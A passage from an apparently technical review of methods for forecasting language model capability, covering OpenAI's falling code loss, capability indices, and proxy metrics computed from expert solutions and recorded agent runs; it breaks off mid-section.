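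The loss also fell unevenly over the period the slow line covers. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than three years of progress at the slow rate of 0.022 a year. It then barely moved until GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. The recent speed-up therefore looks more like the end of a long pause than the acceleration of a steady decline.

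In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that fits this history. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its research and computing power kept growing. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, enough time for another large training run. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it already had. gw does not claim to know this happened, but thinks any more dramatic explanation should have to be more convincing than this one.

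Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, so lowering it from 0.91 to 0.76 would take roughly 35 times the compute, or an equivalent improvement in methods. The figure would be different for OpenAI's code, since the law was fitted to other text. The law also implies that steady growth in compute should bring smaller and smaller absolute reductions in loss, so if the loss instead falls faster over time, there must be some special cause.

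Alternatively, AI may have begun to speed up the research itself. Both explanations fit the data so far, but they lead to different forecasts. A backlog would run out, and the curve should then flatten within a few models. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the fall could continue or get steeper.

Anthropic's data provide a partial check. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4, 2026, in reply to Pachocki (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's account fairly well, since a company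 that never paused would have less catching up to do. The two companies used different test data, so their loss values aren't directly comparable.

### Whether the measurement is at fault

The bend could also come partly from how OpenAI measured loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, while GPT-4o uses o200k, which has about twice as many entries. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart does not correct for this change. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that compressed the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of 0.91 / 0.95, or about 0.96, and would look worse than GPT-4.

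An uncorrected tokenizer change would therefore hide real progress, about two years' worth at the slow rate in this example, and could make the plateau after GPT-4 look flatter than it was. But it is a poor explanation for a sudden fall that began nearly two years after the change, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

Toby Ord has raised another objection, that loss on code may have fallen faster than loss on other text because developers have put more emphasis on code in recent training. A curve based on code would then exaggerate the general improvement. Ivanov addresses this objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which tested 19 open-weight models on three datasets each of web text, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. The models' results on the three groups correlated strongly, and switching between groups made little difference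 to Ivanov's conclusions, although single datasets sometimes agreed less well.

The reply supports using code as a test in general, but it is a weaker defense of OpenAI's curve, because even with a high correlation among open models, the loss of OpenAI's models could have fallen faster on code than on prose. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

Some of OpenAI's later models may also have an unfair advantage if OpenAI's sample includes code that its own models wrote. Xuyang and colleagues kept model-written code out of their test data because models predict text from their own family more easily.

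### Why capability indices did not bend

If the fall in loss reflects a real jump in ability, the jump should also appear in other measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI fits to the results of many benchmarks, has no break in early 2026. Neither does METR's similar index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update.

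Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR note on December 5, 2026, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more output. A reasoning model that uses its output tokens well can beat one that has a better base model but uses them badly. Both indices let models use output tokens freely, so they reflect both abilities, while loss reflects only the first. METR thinks the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. The explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

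The indices did accelerate earlier. In a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that the best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's models caused nearly all of that acceleration. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly only in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suspects was the same change arriving later. OpenAI's scores therefore sped up while its models' loss was almost flat. That is what one would expect if the progress of those years came from better use of output tokens rather than better base models.

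Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures. The acceleration coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computing power spent on each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. These changes came within a few months of each other, so Epoch AI could not separate their effects. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a benchmark that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. These restrictions may give a model less chance to benefit from the new training.

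METR's explanation implies that the gains from better use of output tokens slowed at about the same time as base models began improving much faster, since the indices kept growing at the same pace in 2026. This is possible, but METR's note does not establish it. The bend in loss could also be smaller than it looks, for the reasons above.

### How much post-training adds at the same loss

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their ECI capability scores as 127 and 149. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI scores rise by 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of frontier progress. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

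Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic. According to Techkoll, he writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability, measured partly by ECI, with almost no change in loss. He still calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, though not the effect of later training.

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without any change in loss. The 19 models in the analysis are all reasoning models for which both an ECI score and the underlying base model are available. They range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation of this form:

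$$\text{ECI} = a + b\,\ell + c\,t$$

Here $\ell$ is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, $t$ is the release date of the finished model in years, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Two models with the same $\ell$ can differ in predicted score only because of their release dates, so $c$ is the yearly improvement at a fixed loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 ECI points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If a model from January 2025 and another from July 2026 have base models that predict text equally well, the newer one's predicted score is about 10 points higher.

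For comparison, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method to the best open-weight reasoning models and found that their scores rose by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss, at 6.9 points a year, was about half as fast as this overall progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%).

Loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). But three constants fitted to 19 models will describe those models better than they predict new ones. The two rates in the division also come from different groups, 6.9 from models of every size and 13.3 only from those at the top. Ivanov tried several variations. The more drastic ones, such as using a single developer's models, could move the result noticeably, but 52% stayed within the error bars of every variation. And $c$ captures everything apart from loss that changed with time, which certainly includes better post-training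 but could also include training aimed at the benchmarks behind the index.

The estimate probably understates how much post-training can do. At 6.9 points a year, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would take more than three years, but OpenAI released the two models less than a year apart. The gain was this large because o3 was a reasoning model and GPT-4o was not. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so the estimate covers how fast they improved but leaves out the jump that came with their invention. A forecaster who uses the 6.9 points to predict the next few years assumes that no change of that size is coming.

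Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Their developers may spend more on post-training, and they would have a reason to spend even more if they had to limit loss. Lorica mentions this as one of Kaplan's concerns.

### Measuring a model whose developer wants a particular result

Loss is easy to manipulate once a developer has a reason to. Ivanov gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. Ivanov suspects that developers could find less obvious ways to make a strong model look weak.

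A developer who wants a model to look strong can train it on text that resembles the test set. Huang and colleagues addressed this by collecting new text for each round of testing, which takes little work because the text needs no labels or worked answers. OpenAI instead tests on private code, so outsiders can't train on it or repeat the measurement. Testing another company's models on the same code would require OpenAI to run them itself or share the code.

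## Scoring a model on written expert solutions

An evaluator can forecast a model's result on a particular test by running reference solutions to the test's tasks, rather than general text, through the model in a forward pass. Patel and colleagues developed this idea into a general method in May 2026, building on simpler attempts that used only the loss.

### Loss on the correct answer

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict the multiple-choice scores of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from much smaller models. For each question, they measured a model's bits per byte on the correct answer given the question, ignoring the wrong answers, and called this the task loss.

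Their forecast has two steps. The first predicts the task loss $L$ from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The second step converts the task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

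Weak models that guess at random are at one end of the curve, and strong models that score close to 100% are at the other. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the constants to 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training all 16 took about 1% of the compute used to train the two large models.

The forecasts came within 2 percentage points on four of the eight benchmarks, and the average error was about 4 points. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and data, without the task loss, raised the average error to more than 30 points. On three of the benchmarks, including both parts of ARC, a set of school science questions, loss on ordinary web text gave more accurate forecasts than the task loss did.

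Small models can also help a developer choose training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, or corpora. For each corpus, it used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three runs of each. Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 possible pairs of corpora in which the corpus that gives better results with small models also does so with 1-billion-parameter models. Ranking the corpora by the benchmark scores of 150-million-parameter models gave a decision accuracy of about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. None of eight scaling-law methods did better for the same compute.

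On coding benchmarks such as HumanEval, models this small solve almost nothing, so their scores were nearly useless for predicting which large model would do better. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability the small models gave to the correct program, decision accuracy rose to about 80%. The same change did not help on two math benchmarks, GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH. Decision accuracy exceeded 80% there only when they also judged the large models by the probability of the correct solution, rather than by the number of problems solved.

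In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) replaced accuracy with BPB on the correct solution, which raised decision accuracy from 51% to 90% on MATH and from 46% to 77% on GSM8K. They made this replacement for both the small and the large models, so the result shows that small models can predict which corpus will give a large model lower loss on math solutions. It does not show that they can predict which corpus will give a large model more correct answers.

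BPB is still valuable during development because it is much steadier than accuracy. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores among models by the random variation between one model's last few checkpoints. On MATH, this ratio was 1.9 for accuracy and 88.6 for BPB. Developers still use BPB. For example, the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), on an experimental language model, gives BPB on the reference solutions of GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP, another coding benchmark.

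### Reasoning traces and weighted loss

Many benchmarks supply only a letter, a number or a phrase as the correct answer, which leaves the model very little text to predict. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, had a strong model write out its reasoning for each question, at a cost of under $10 per benchmark. They then measured a small model's loss on that reasoning. Their method, rBridge, multiplies the loss on each token by a weight:

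$$\text{rBridge}_i = -\log p_{\text{small}}(t_i)\cdot w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the strong model's probability for the token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two models may split text into tokens differently, so Koh and colleagues assign the probabilities to letters and average them within each of the small model's tokens. The weighting assumes that a strong model gives higher probabilities to the steps a solution needs than to its layout and phrasing. If the small model gives two tokens a probability of 0.25 each, each has a loss of 2 bits. With weights of 0.9 and 0.3, they contribute 1.8 and 0.6.

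Koh and colleagues tested this on models with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained on the same data, at 15 checkpoints. They fitted a curve to predict the large model's score from the small model's measurement. Across six benchmarks, the average error was 5.2 percentage points with loss on the benchmark's own answers and 1.4 points with rBridge. Unweighted loss on the same reasoning had an error of 1.5 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from having a full line of reasoning to predict.

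### Eighty metrics from one forward pass

Loss uses only the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Patel and colleagues compute ten statistics from the model's whole next-token distribution. Suppose an expert solution contains the words "the determinant equals", each one token. The model gives "the" a probability of 0.80 and "equals" 0.60, and both are its top guesses. For the second word, its top guess is "matrix" at 0.40, and "determinant" ranks third at 0.10.

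| Statistic | What it measures | "the" | "determinant" | "equals" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cost of the expert's token, in bits | 0.32 | 3.32 | 0.74 |
| Top-1 accuracy | Whether the expert's token is the top guess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 accuracy | Whether it is among the top 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 accuracy | Whether it is among the top 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-5 accuracy | Whether it is among the top 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
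| Rank | Its place in the model's ordering | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Margin | Top guess's probability minus that of the expert's token | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong-confidence | Top guess's probability when it is wrong, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability, from 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Most models predict punctuation and common words well, so a plain average over all tokens can hide the differences between them. Patel and colleagues therefore average each statistic in eight ways. One gives every token equal weight. Others weight a token by the probability the model gave it, by the model's entropy at that point, or by how often the token occurs in the whole set of solutions. Three more reverse these, using one minus the probability, one minus the entropy and one minus the frequency. The last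 favors tokens whose loss is close to the average for the solution. Ten statistics and eight weightings make 80 proxy metrics, each with the form

$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t s\, m_t\, w_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where $m_t$ is the statistic at token $t$, $w_t$ is the weight, and $s$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a higher value always means a better model. The result for a benchmark is the average over its tasks, and over experts if there is more than one solution per task.

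Take top-1 accuracy with a weight for rarity, and say the three words have weights of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The model's top guess was right, wrong and right, so the metric is

$$\frac{1(0.2) + 0(0.9) + 1(0.5)}{0.2 + 0.9 + 0.5} = \frac{0.7}{1.6} \approx 0.44$$

The unweighted value is 2/3, or 0.67. The weighted value is lower because the model missed the rarest word. These weights exaggerate the effect, because if a token's frequency is its share of all tokens, even a very common token would have a rarity weight above 0.9.

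Patel and colleagues score only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, because this worked better than using all of it. They also keep solutions that end in a wrong answer, since a forecaster may not be able to identify them. Computing the metrics took under five minutes for each model and benchmark on their four AI chips. Generating one set of answers to 100 problems took about two hours, and they needed five sets for a stable score.

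### Why a model can follow a solution it could not write

In a forward pass, the model predicts each token from the expert's text up to that point. If it guesses wrong, the expert's token still comes next, so the following prediction is still based on correct reasoning. A model that writes its own solution has to continue from its own text, so one early mistake can make the rest of the solution wrong.

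Suppose every problem on a test takes 20 steps, all of which must be right. One model picks the right step 80% of the time and another 70%. Working alone, the first solves a problem with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, and the second with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. On 100 problems, the first would solve about one and the second probably none, which is too small a difference to rank them by. Scored on expert solutions to the same problems, the models would agree with 80% and 70% of the 2,000 steps, a difference easily large enough to rank them.

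The example assumes that following a step and finding it are equally hard, which is often false. Once an expert has written down a clever substitution, the rest may be routine algebra that a mediocre model predicts easily. Scoring only the last 1,000 tokens probably makes this problem worse, because a reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens and may have made the important choices long before the end. The method therefore works only if models that are better at following expert reasoning are also better at producing it. Patel and colleagues tested this assumption in three settings.

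### Ranking 18 models on tests they had not taken

The first experiment used 18 reasoning models with publicly available weights and 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The tests were two math competitions (AIME and HMMT), programming olympiad problems (USACO), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and parts of two broad academic benchmarks (MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA). Three other open models, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B, wrote the expert solutions.

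Nobody knows in advance which of the 80 metrics to use, so the researchers chose using benchmarks with known scores. They held out two of the six benchmarks and took the scores of a random 60% of the models on the other four. They then looked for the metric or combination of metrics that best reproduced the rankings from those scores, and used it to rank all 18 models on the two held-out benchmarks. They repeated this for all 15 ways of holding out two benchmarks, with 20 random selections of models.

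| Predictor | Average ρ on held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Loss on FineWeb web pages | 0.36 |
| Best single metric | 0.54 |
| Combination of three metrics | 0.78 |
| Linear ranker using all 80 metrics | 0.81 |

The linear ranker multiplies each metric by a coefficient and adds up the results. It learns the coefficients from pairs of models whose order is known. A ρ of 0.81 corresponds to ordering roughly four in five pairs of models correctly, and 0.36 to about five in eight. The ranker did worst on AIME and HMMT, with a ρ of 0.73 on both, and reached 0.87 or 0.88 on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. AIME has only 30 problems and HMMT 93, so noise in the benchmark scores may explain part of the shortfall.

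This result depended on the metric as well as the expert text. On MMLU-Pro, plain loss on the expert solutions had a ρ of only 0.27 with accuracy (counting lower loss as better), compared with 0.52 for loss on web pages. One likely reason is that post-training changes how confident a model is, and confident mistakes increase loss sharply. A model that gives the expert's token a probability of 0.001 has a loss on that token 3.3 bits higher than one that gives it 0.01, even if both rank the token third. Top-k accuracy and rank would be the same for both models. The effect of post-training would also help explain why loss did so well in Huang and colleagues' study of base models, which have not had this training.

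The comparison is somewhat unfair to rBridge, which Koh and colleagues designed for small models that differ in their training data, not for ranking finished models from rival developers. About 11 of the 18 models also had known scores on four related benchmarks, and an evaluator could rank those models by their average score. Patel and colleagues compared their ranker only with the two loss-based methods and not with this obvious alternative, so it is unclear how much the expert solutions add to what cheaper benchmarks already show.

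Nine of the 18 models were also built on Qwen3, and one of the three experts, Qwen3-Next-80B, comes from the same developer. Models from one developer tend to produce similar text, so a candidate could agree with this expert because of that similarity rather than ability. Averaging over three experts reduces this effect, and repeating the ranking without the Qwen expert would show whether any of it remains.

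### Choosing training data with tiny models

In the second experiment, Patel and colleagues used small models, with 4 to 90 million parameters, to try to reproduce the ranking of DataDecide's 25 corpora obtained with 1-billion-parameter models. The scores came from ten multiple-choice benchmarks, much easier than those in the first experiment, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote the expert solutions.

The best metric, top-5 accuracy weighted toward common tokens, had a decision accuracy above 85% at about 1/100,000 of the compute for the target, a 1-billion-parameter model. Compute grows with both model size and training data, so a model 250 times smaller that trains on 250 times less text needs about 60,000 times less compute. A developer who ran the benchmarks on small models instead would need models with more than a tenth of the target's compute to do as well.

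Earlier methods had already greatly reduced the compute needed. Magnusson and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer to get above 80% on several individual benchmarks with 1/10,000 of the compute. rBridge reached 80.8% in Koh and colleagues' own test, which covered two of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues found that the new metric did better than rBridge at almost every budget. But they evaluated all 80 metrics on these corpora and reported the best one, which will look good partly by luck. A developer choosing a metric in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

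Whatever the size of this lead, the newer metrics have a practical advantage over rBridge. They need only the text of the solutions, which a closed model or a person can supply, whereas rBridge needs the strong model's probabilities, which companies often don't reveal.

### Extrapolating a single training run

The third experiment tested whether early checkpoints can predict a model's later scores. It used OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and used them to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. One curve related accuracy to a proxy metric, another to loss on FineWeb, and the third to training compute. For each benchmark, they picked the metric that extrapolated best within the early checkpoints, without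 using the final score.

The errors below are in percentage points, with the smallest for each benchmark in bold.

| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | **0.3** | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | **3.4** |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | **1.1** | 2.5 |
| Winogrande | **1.0** | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | **2.2** | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | **0.1** | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | **0.4** | 2.3 | 12.9 |
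| MMLU | **0.1** | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | **0.0** |
| PIQA | 2.9 | **2.5** | 6.8 |
| Average | **2.4** | 5.9 | 5.5 |

One of the two older methods, loss or compute, was the most accurate on five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues call the proxy comparable in those cases, which is fair for BoolQ, SocialIQA and PIQA but not for ARC Easy or OpenBookQA. The proxy had the better average because it avoided very large errors. Its worst error was 6.9 points, while loss and compute each missed by about 13 points at least once. The proxy was more accurate than loss on seven benchmarks, and more accurate than compute on seven. A developer who couldn't tell which method would suit a given benchmark would have done best to use the proxy throughout, but this result comes from one model and one training run.

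The developer also has to predict the metric's value at the later checkpoint before that checkpoint exists. Patel and colleagues tested this separately on the six harder benchmarks, fitting each metric up to 350,000 steps and extrapolating to nearly four times as many. The average error was 3% of the range the metric covered during training. For post-training checkpoints, where they extrapolated to almost twice the number of steps, the average error was 3.8%, but the error on the 30 problems of AIME was 11%. They did not combine these stages into a forecast of accuracy on the harder benchmarks, and forecasts that chain several fitted curves together have often failed.

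### Whether human solutions work

Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, states that the same method works with human-written solutions. The experiments don't show this, because a language model wrote every solution they used, although the paper's abstract describes the solutions as expert-written. Whether human-written solutions work matters most for tasks that no model can yet do well, such as much of drug discovery, because forecasters would have to rely on people to write the solutions.

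Koh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. For each benchmark, they measured loss on the benchmark's reference text and on reasoning written by a strong model, then compared how accurately each loss predicted a larger model's score. The reference text is a human-written worked solution for GSM8K and MATH500 (a 500-problem sample of MATH), a human-written program for HumanEval, and only a short answer for the other three benchmarks.

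| Benchmark | Its own reference text | Error with its own text | Error with a model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Worked solution | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| MATH500 | Worked solution | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval | Program | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| ARC Challenge | Short answer | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | Short answer | 12.6 | 0.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Short answer | 5.5 | 2.2 |

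The human text did nearly as well on MATH500 and HumanEval, somewhat worse on GSM8K, and much worse where it was only a few words long. Full human solutions therefore seem to carry most of the same information. *DataDecide* partly supports this. The probability that models assigned to human-written programs predicted which corpora produced models that were better at coding, but the probability of human math solutions did not predict math scores. This may be because 1-billion-parameter models solve so few of the math problems that their ranking is mostly noise.

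The style of a solution could matter most when comparing finished models from different developers, and none of this evidence covers that case. Several studies found that models predict human text less well than text by other models. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024), two open models had consistently higher perplexity on human answers than on language models' answers to the same questions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports the same pattern for passages in collections used to test search systems.

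Experts also skip steps that a model would need to spell out, because they write for human readers, as Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) explain in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*. In one geometry solution, the expert assumes without proof that an angle is acute. Human solutions also lack the false starts and corrections that fill a reasoning model's own work. According to *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), people usually write up a solution after they have solved the problem, and often put a conclusion before the steps that support it. A model may assign the conclusion a low probability at that point, even if it would have reached the same conclusion by itself.

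These studies are mostly about training models on human solutions, and a style that is bad for training is not necessarily bad for ranking models. If human text made every model's predictions worse by the same amount, their ranking would not change. But the ranking could be wrong if human text affects some models more than others. For example, a model that has learned through reinforcement learning to check its work may predict a check where a textbook goes straight to the next step. A weaker model with less of this training may predict the textbook's next sentence better and so score higher.

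An evaluator could have a language model fill in the missing steps first. Mendes and colleagues do this to prepare training data, giving a model the expert's solution and having it write a longer version in its own style. They found that the model sometimes forced a derivation to reach the result given in the expert's solution. If the rewritten solutions were used to rank models, they might also favor models related to the one that rewrote them.

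Expert solutions are expensive, but the cost is less of an obstacle because the same solutions can be used to score many models. Mendes and colleagues cite a price that could exceed $1,000 for one expert solution to a hard problem, so 100 solutions might cost $100,000. Having experts grade one model on GDPval is estimated to cost about as much, and the grading has to be repeated for each new model.

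### Other correct solutions

A geometry problem may have one proof by coordinates and another by similar triangles. If the expert used triangles, a model that usually uses coordinates will assign low probability to the first few words of the proof. Those words make the approach clear, so how well the model predicts the rest depends on its ability with that kind of proof. The penalty for usually using another method therefore falls mostly on a few tokens. Giving more weight to improbable tokens would magnify that penalty, and a plain average would mostly hide it.

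Scoring only the end of a long solution also reduces the penalty, because the choice of method usually comes earlier. This helps less with human solutions, many of which are shorter than 1,000 tokens and would be scored in full. It also doesn't help a model that is excellent with coordinates but poor with triangles, which could solve the problem using coordinates and still score badly on a written solution that uses triangles.

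The natural remedy is to use several solutions to each problem. Patel and colleagues average over their experts, so a model that follows one approach perfectly and another badly gets a middling score. An evaluator who wants to know only whether the model can solve the problem might prefer to use the model's best match. The choice matters more for open-ended work, because two good legal memos on the same question may share few sentences. A finished memo also contains little of the reasoning that went into it.

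### Solutions in the training data

If a model has seen a solution during training, it can predict the text from memory. Benchmark scores have the same problem, but the proxy may be more sensitive to it. To benefit on the benchmark, a model has to recall the solution from the question alone. When the proxy scores a solution, the model also sees the solution's earlier words, which help it predict the next one. A model that could never reproduce the solution from the question might therefore still predict much of it almost perfectly.

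Human solutions are especially likely to end up in training data because so many are public. Reference solutions for GSM8K and HumanEval have been online since 2021. Mendes and colleagues took their competition solutions from a community wiki and from the website of Evan Chen, a coach of the US math olympiad team, and model developers can collect the same pages. Using solutions newly generated by a model avoids word-for-word copying, but the candidate model may still have trained on the problem or on a similar solution. Patel and colleagues did not test how leaked solutions would affect their rankings.

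An evaluator can commission new solutions and keep them private, as OpenAI does with the code for its loss curve. Where only public solutions exist, paraphrasing them would give a rough check for memorization. If one model's predictions get much worse on the paraphrase while other models' predictions hardly change, that model has probably memorized the originals. The paraphrase should preserve every step, because otherwise the scores will also reflect a change in difficulty.

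### What a forecaster needs to use the method

A forecaster first has to decide which metrics to trust. When the researchers could use only one metric in the first experiment, they chose rarity-weighted top-1 accuracy most often, but only 32% of the time. Top-5 accuracy weighted toward common tokens worked best for choosing training data. In the best three-metric combination for ranking the 18 models, however, it has a negative coefficient, so agreeing with the expert on common tokens counts against a model.

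Learning a good combination requires known scores from other tests. The linear ranker reached 0.81 when it learned from four benchmarks, and still reached 0.74 with three benchmarks and half the models. With a single benchmark, it fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models had known scores. A forecaster would need perhaps ten models with results on several cheap tests of a similar kind, plus reference solutions for the expensive test. The forecaster would get only a ranking, which can't show whether even the best model is good enough to use.

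The method also requires the candidate model's probabilities for text that someone else wrote. Anyone can get these from a model with public weights. The companies behind the leading closed models often don't provide them, so for now outside evaluators would need special access or have to rely on the developer's measurements.

Patel and colleagues also have not tested the method on the expensive evaluations that motivate it. All six hard benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and the team had full scores for every model, which they needed to measure the proxy's accuracy. They have not tried the method on open-ended writing or other expert-graded work, or on agentic tasks, where the text to predict would include tool calls and the environment's replies as well as an expert's reasoning.

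## Scoring a model on recorded agent runs

A record of a successful run can serve as the written solution that multi-step agent tasks lack. In a bug-fixing task, the record contains the task, the agent's commands, the environment's output and the edit that fixed the bug. An evaluator can give another model the record up to that edit and measure how well the model predicts, recognizes or produces the rest.

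Developers want this mainly for base models. Post-training a coding agent is expensive, so a developer with several base models needs to know which one to invest in, and running them on the agentic evaluation rarely helps. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, starting them from only the task description. Five solved nothing, although their post-trained versions score between 39% and 81%. The sixth, Qwen 3.5 35B, solved 20.2%, but its post-trained version ranks only fourth. The base model had probably seen more agent transcripts in training than the others.

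### The coverage principle

Base models that solve nothing can still differ in how close they are to solving something. Reinforcement learning samples many attempts from a model and makes the successful ones more likely, so it has little to work with if good attempts almost never occur. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give this idea a precise form with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

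$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here $x$ is a task, $\pi$ is the distribution of answers the model should be able to give, $y$ is an answer drawn from $\pi$, and $\hat\pi$ is the model. $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of answers drawn from $\pi$ that are at most $1/N$ as likely under the model as under $\pi$, so a lower value is better.

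Suppose each of ten problems has a single correct answer, which $\pi$ always gives. Model A gives every correct answer a probability of 1/64. Model B gives nine of them a probability of 1/4 and the last one a probability of about one in 4 trillion. Both models have an average loss of 6 bits on the correct answers, so average loss can't distinguish them. But $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ is 1 for model A and 0.1 for model B. With 16 attempts per problem, A would solve about 22% of the problems and B about 89%. With 1,000 attempts, A would solve practically all of them and B would still solve only 90%.

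Chen and colleagues prove that a low $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is necessary and sufficient for success when a system draws about $N$ answers and keeps the best one. They think reinforcement learning also needs some form of coverage, but say this is less well understood. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the loss kept falling. For large $N$, coverage predicted pass@N better than loss did.

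Computing coverage exactly for coding agents would require the full distribution of good runs, which nobody knows. Yu and colleagues use successful runs by strong agents as samples from that distribution.

### Finding the decisive step

A run on a coding task may have dozens of steps, in which the agent reads files, searches the repository and tries things out. Another capable agent could do these in a different order, so a model that gives the recorded steps a low probability isn't necessarily worse. Yu and colleagues therefore look for the step at which the run succeeded. They collected successful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, replayed them in fresh copies of the repository, and ran the task's own tests on the code as it stood after a given step. The decisive step is

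$$T^* = \min\{T\in C : V(P_{\le T})=1\}$$

where $C$ is the set of steps that changed code, $P_{\le T}$ is all the code changes up to and including step $T$, and $V$ is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

Suppose an agent changed code at steps 8, 12, 19 and 25, and the tests failed after steps 8 and 12 but passed after steps 19 and 25, so the decisive step is 19. The model being evaluated gets the record of steps 1 to 18, and its task concerns the agent's action at step 19. A binary search for the decisive step rules out half of the remaining candidates with each round of tests, so a run with 64 code changes needs about seven rounds. This shortcut assumes that once the tests pass, later changes don't break the code again.

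Passing the tests shows only that an action works in combination with everything before it. If a bug needed changes in three files, the decisive step may be only the last change. Finding the faulty file can also be harder than fixing it, and by the decisive step the file can usually be identified from the earlier record. As with written solutions, the method works only if models that are better at continuing good work are also better at starting it.

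### Predicting, choosing and continuing

The cheapest of Yu and colleagues' three measurements, Decisive-Action BPB, is the model's bits per byte on the recorded action:

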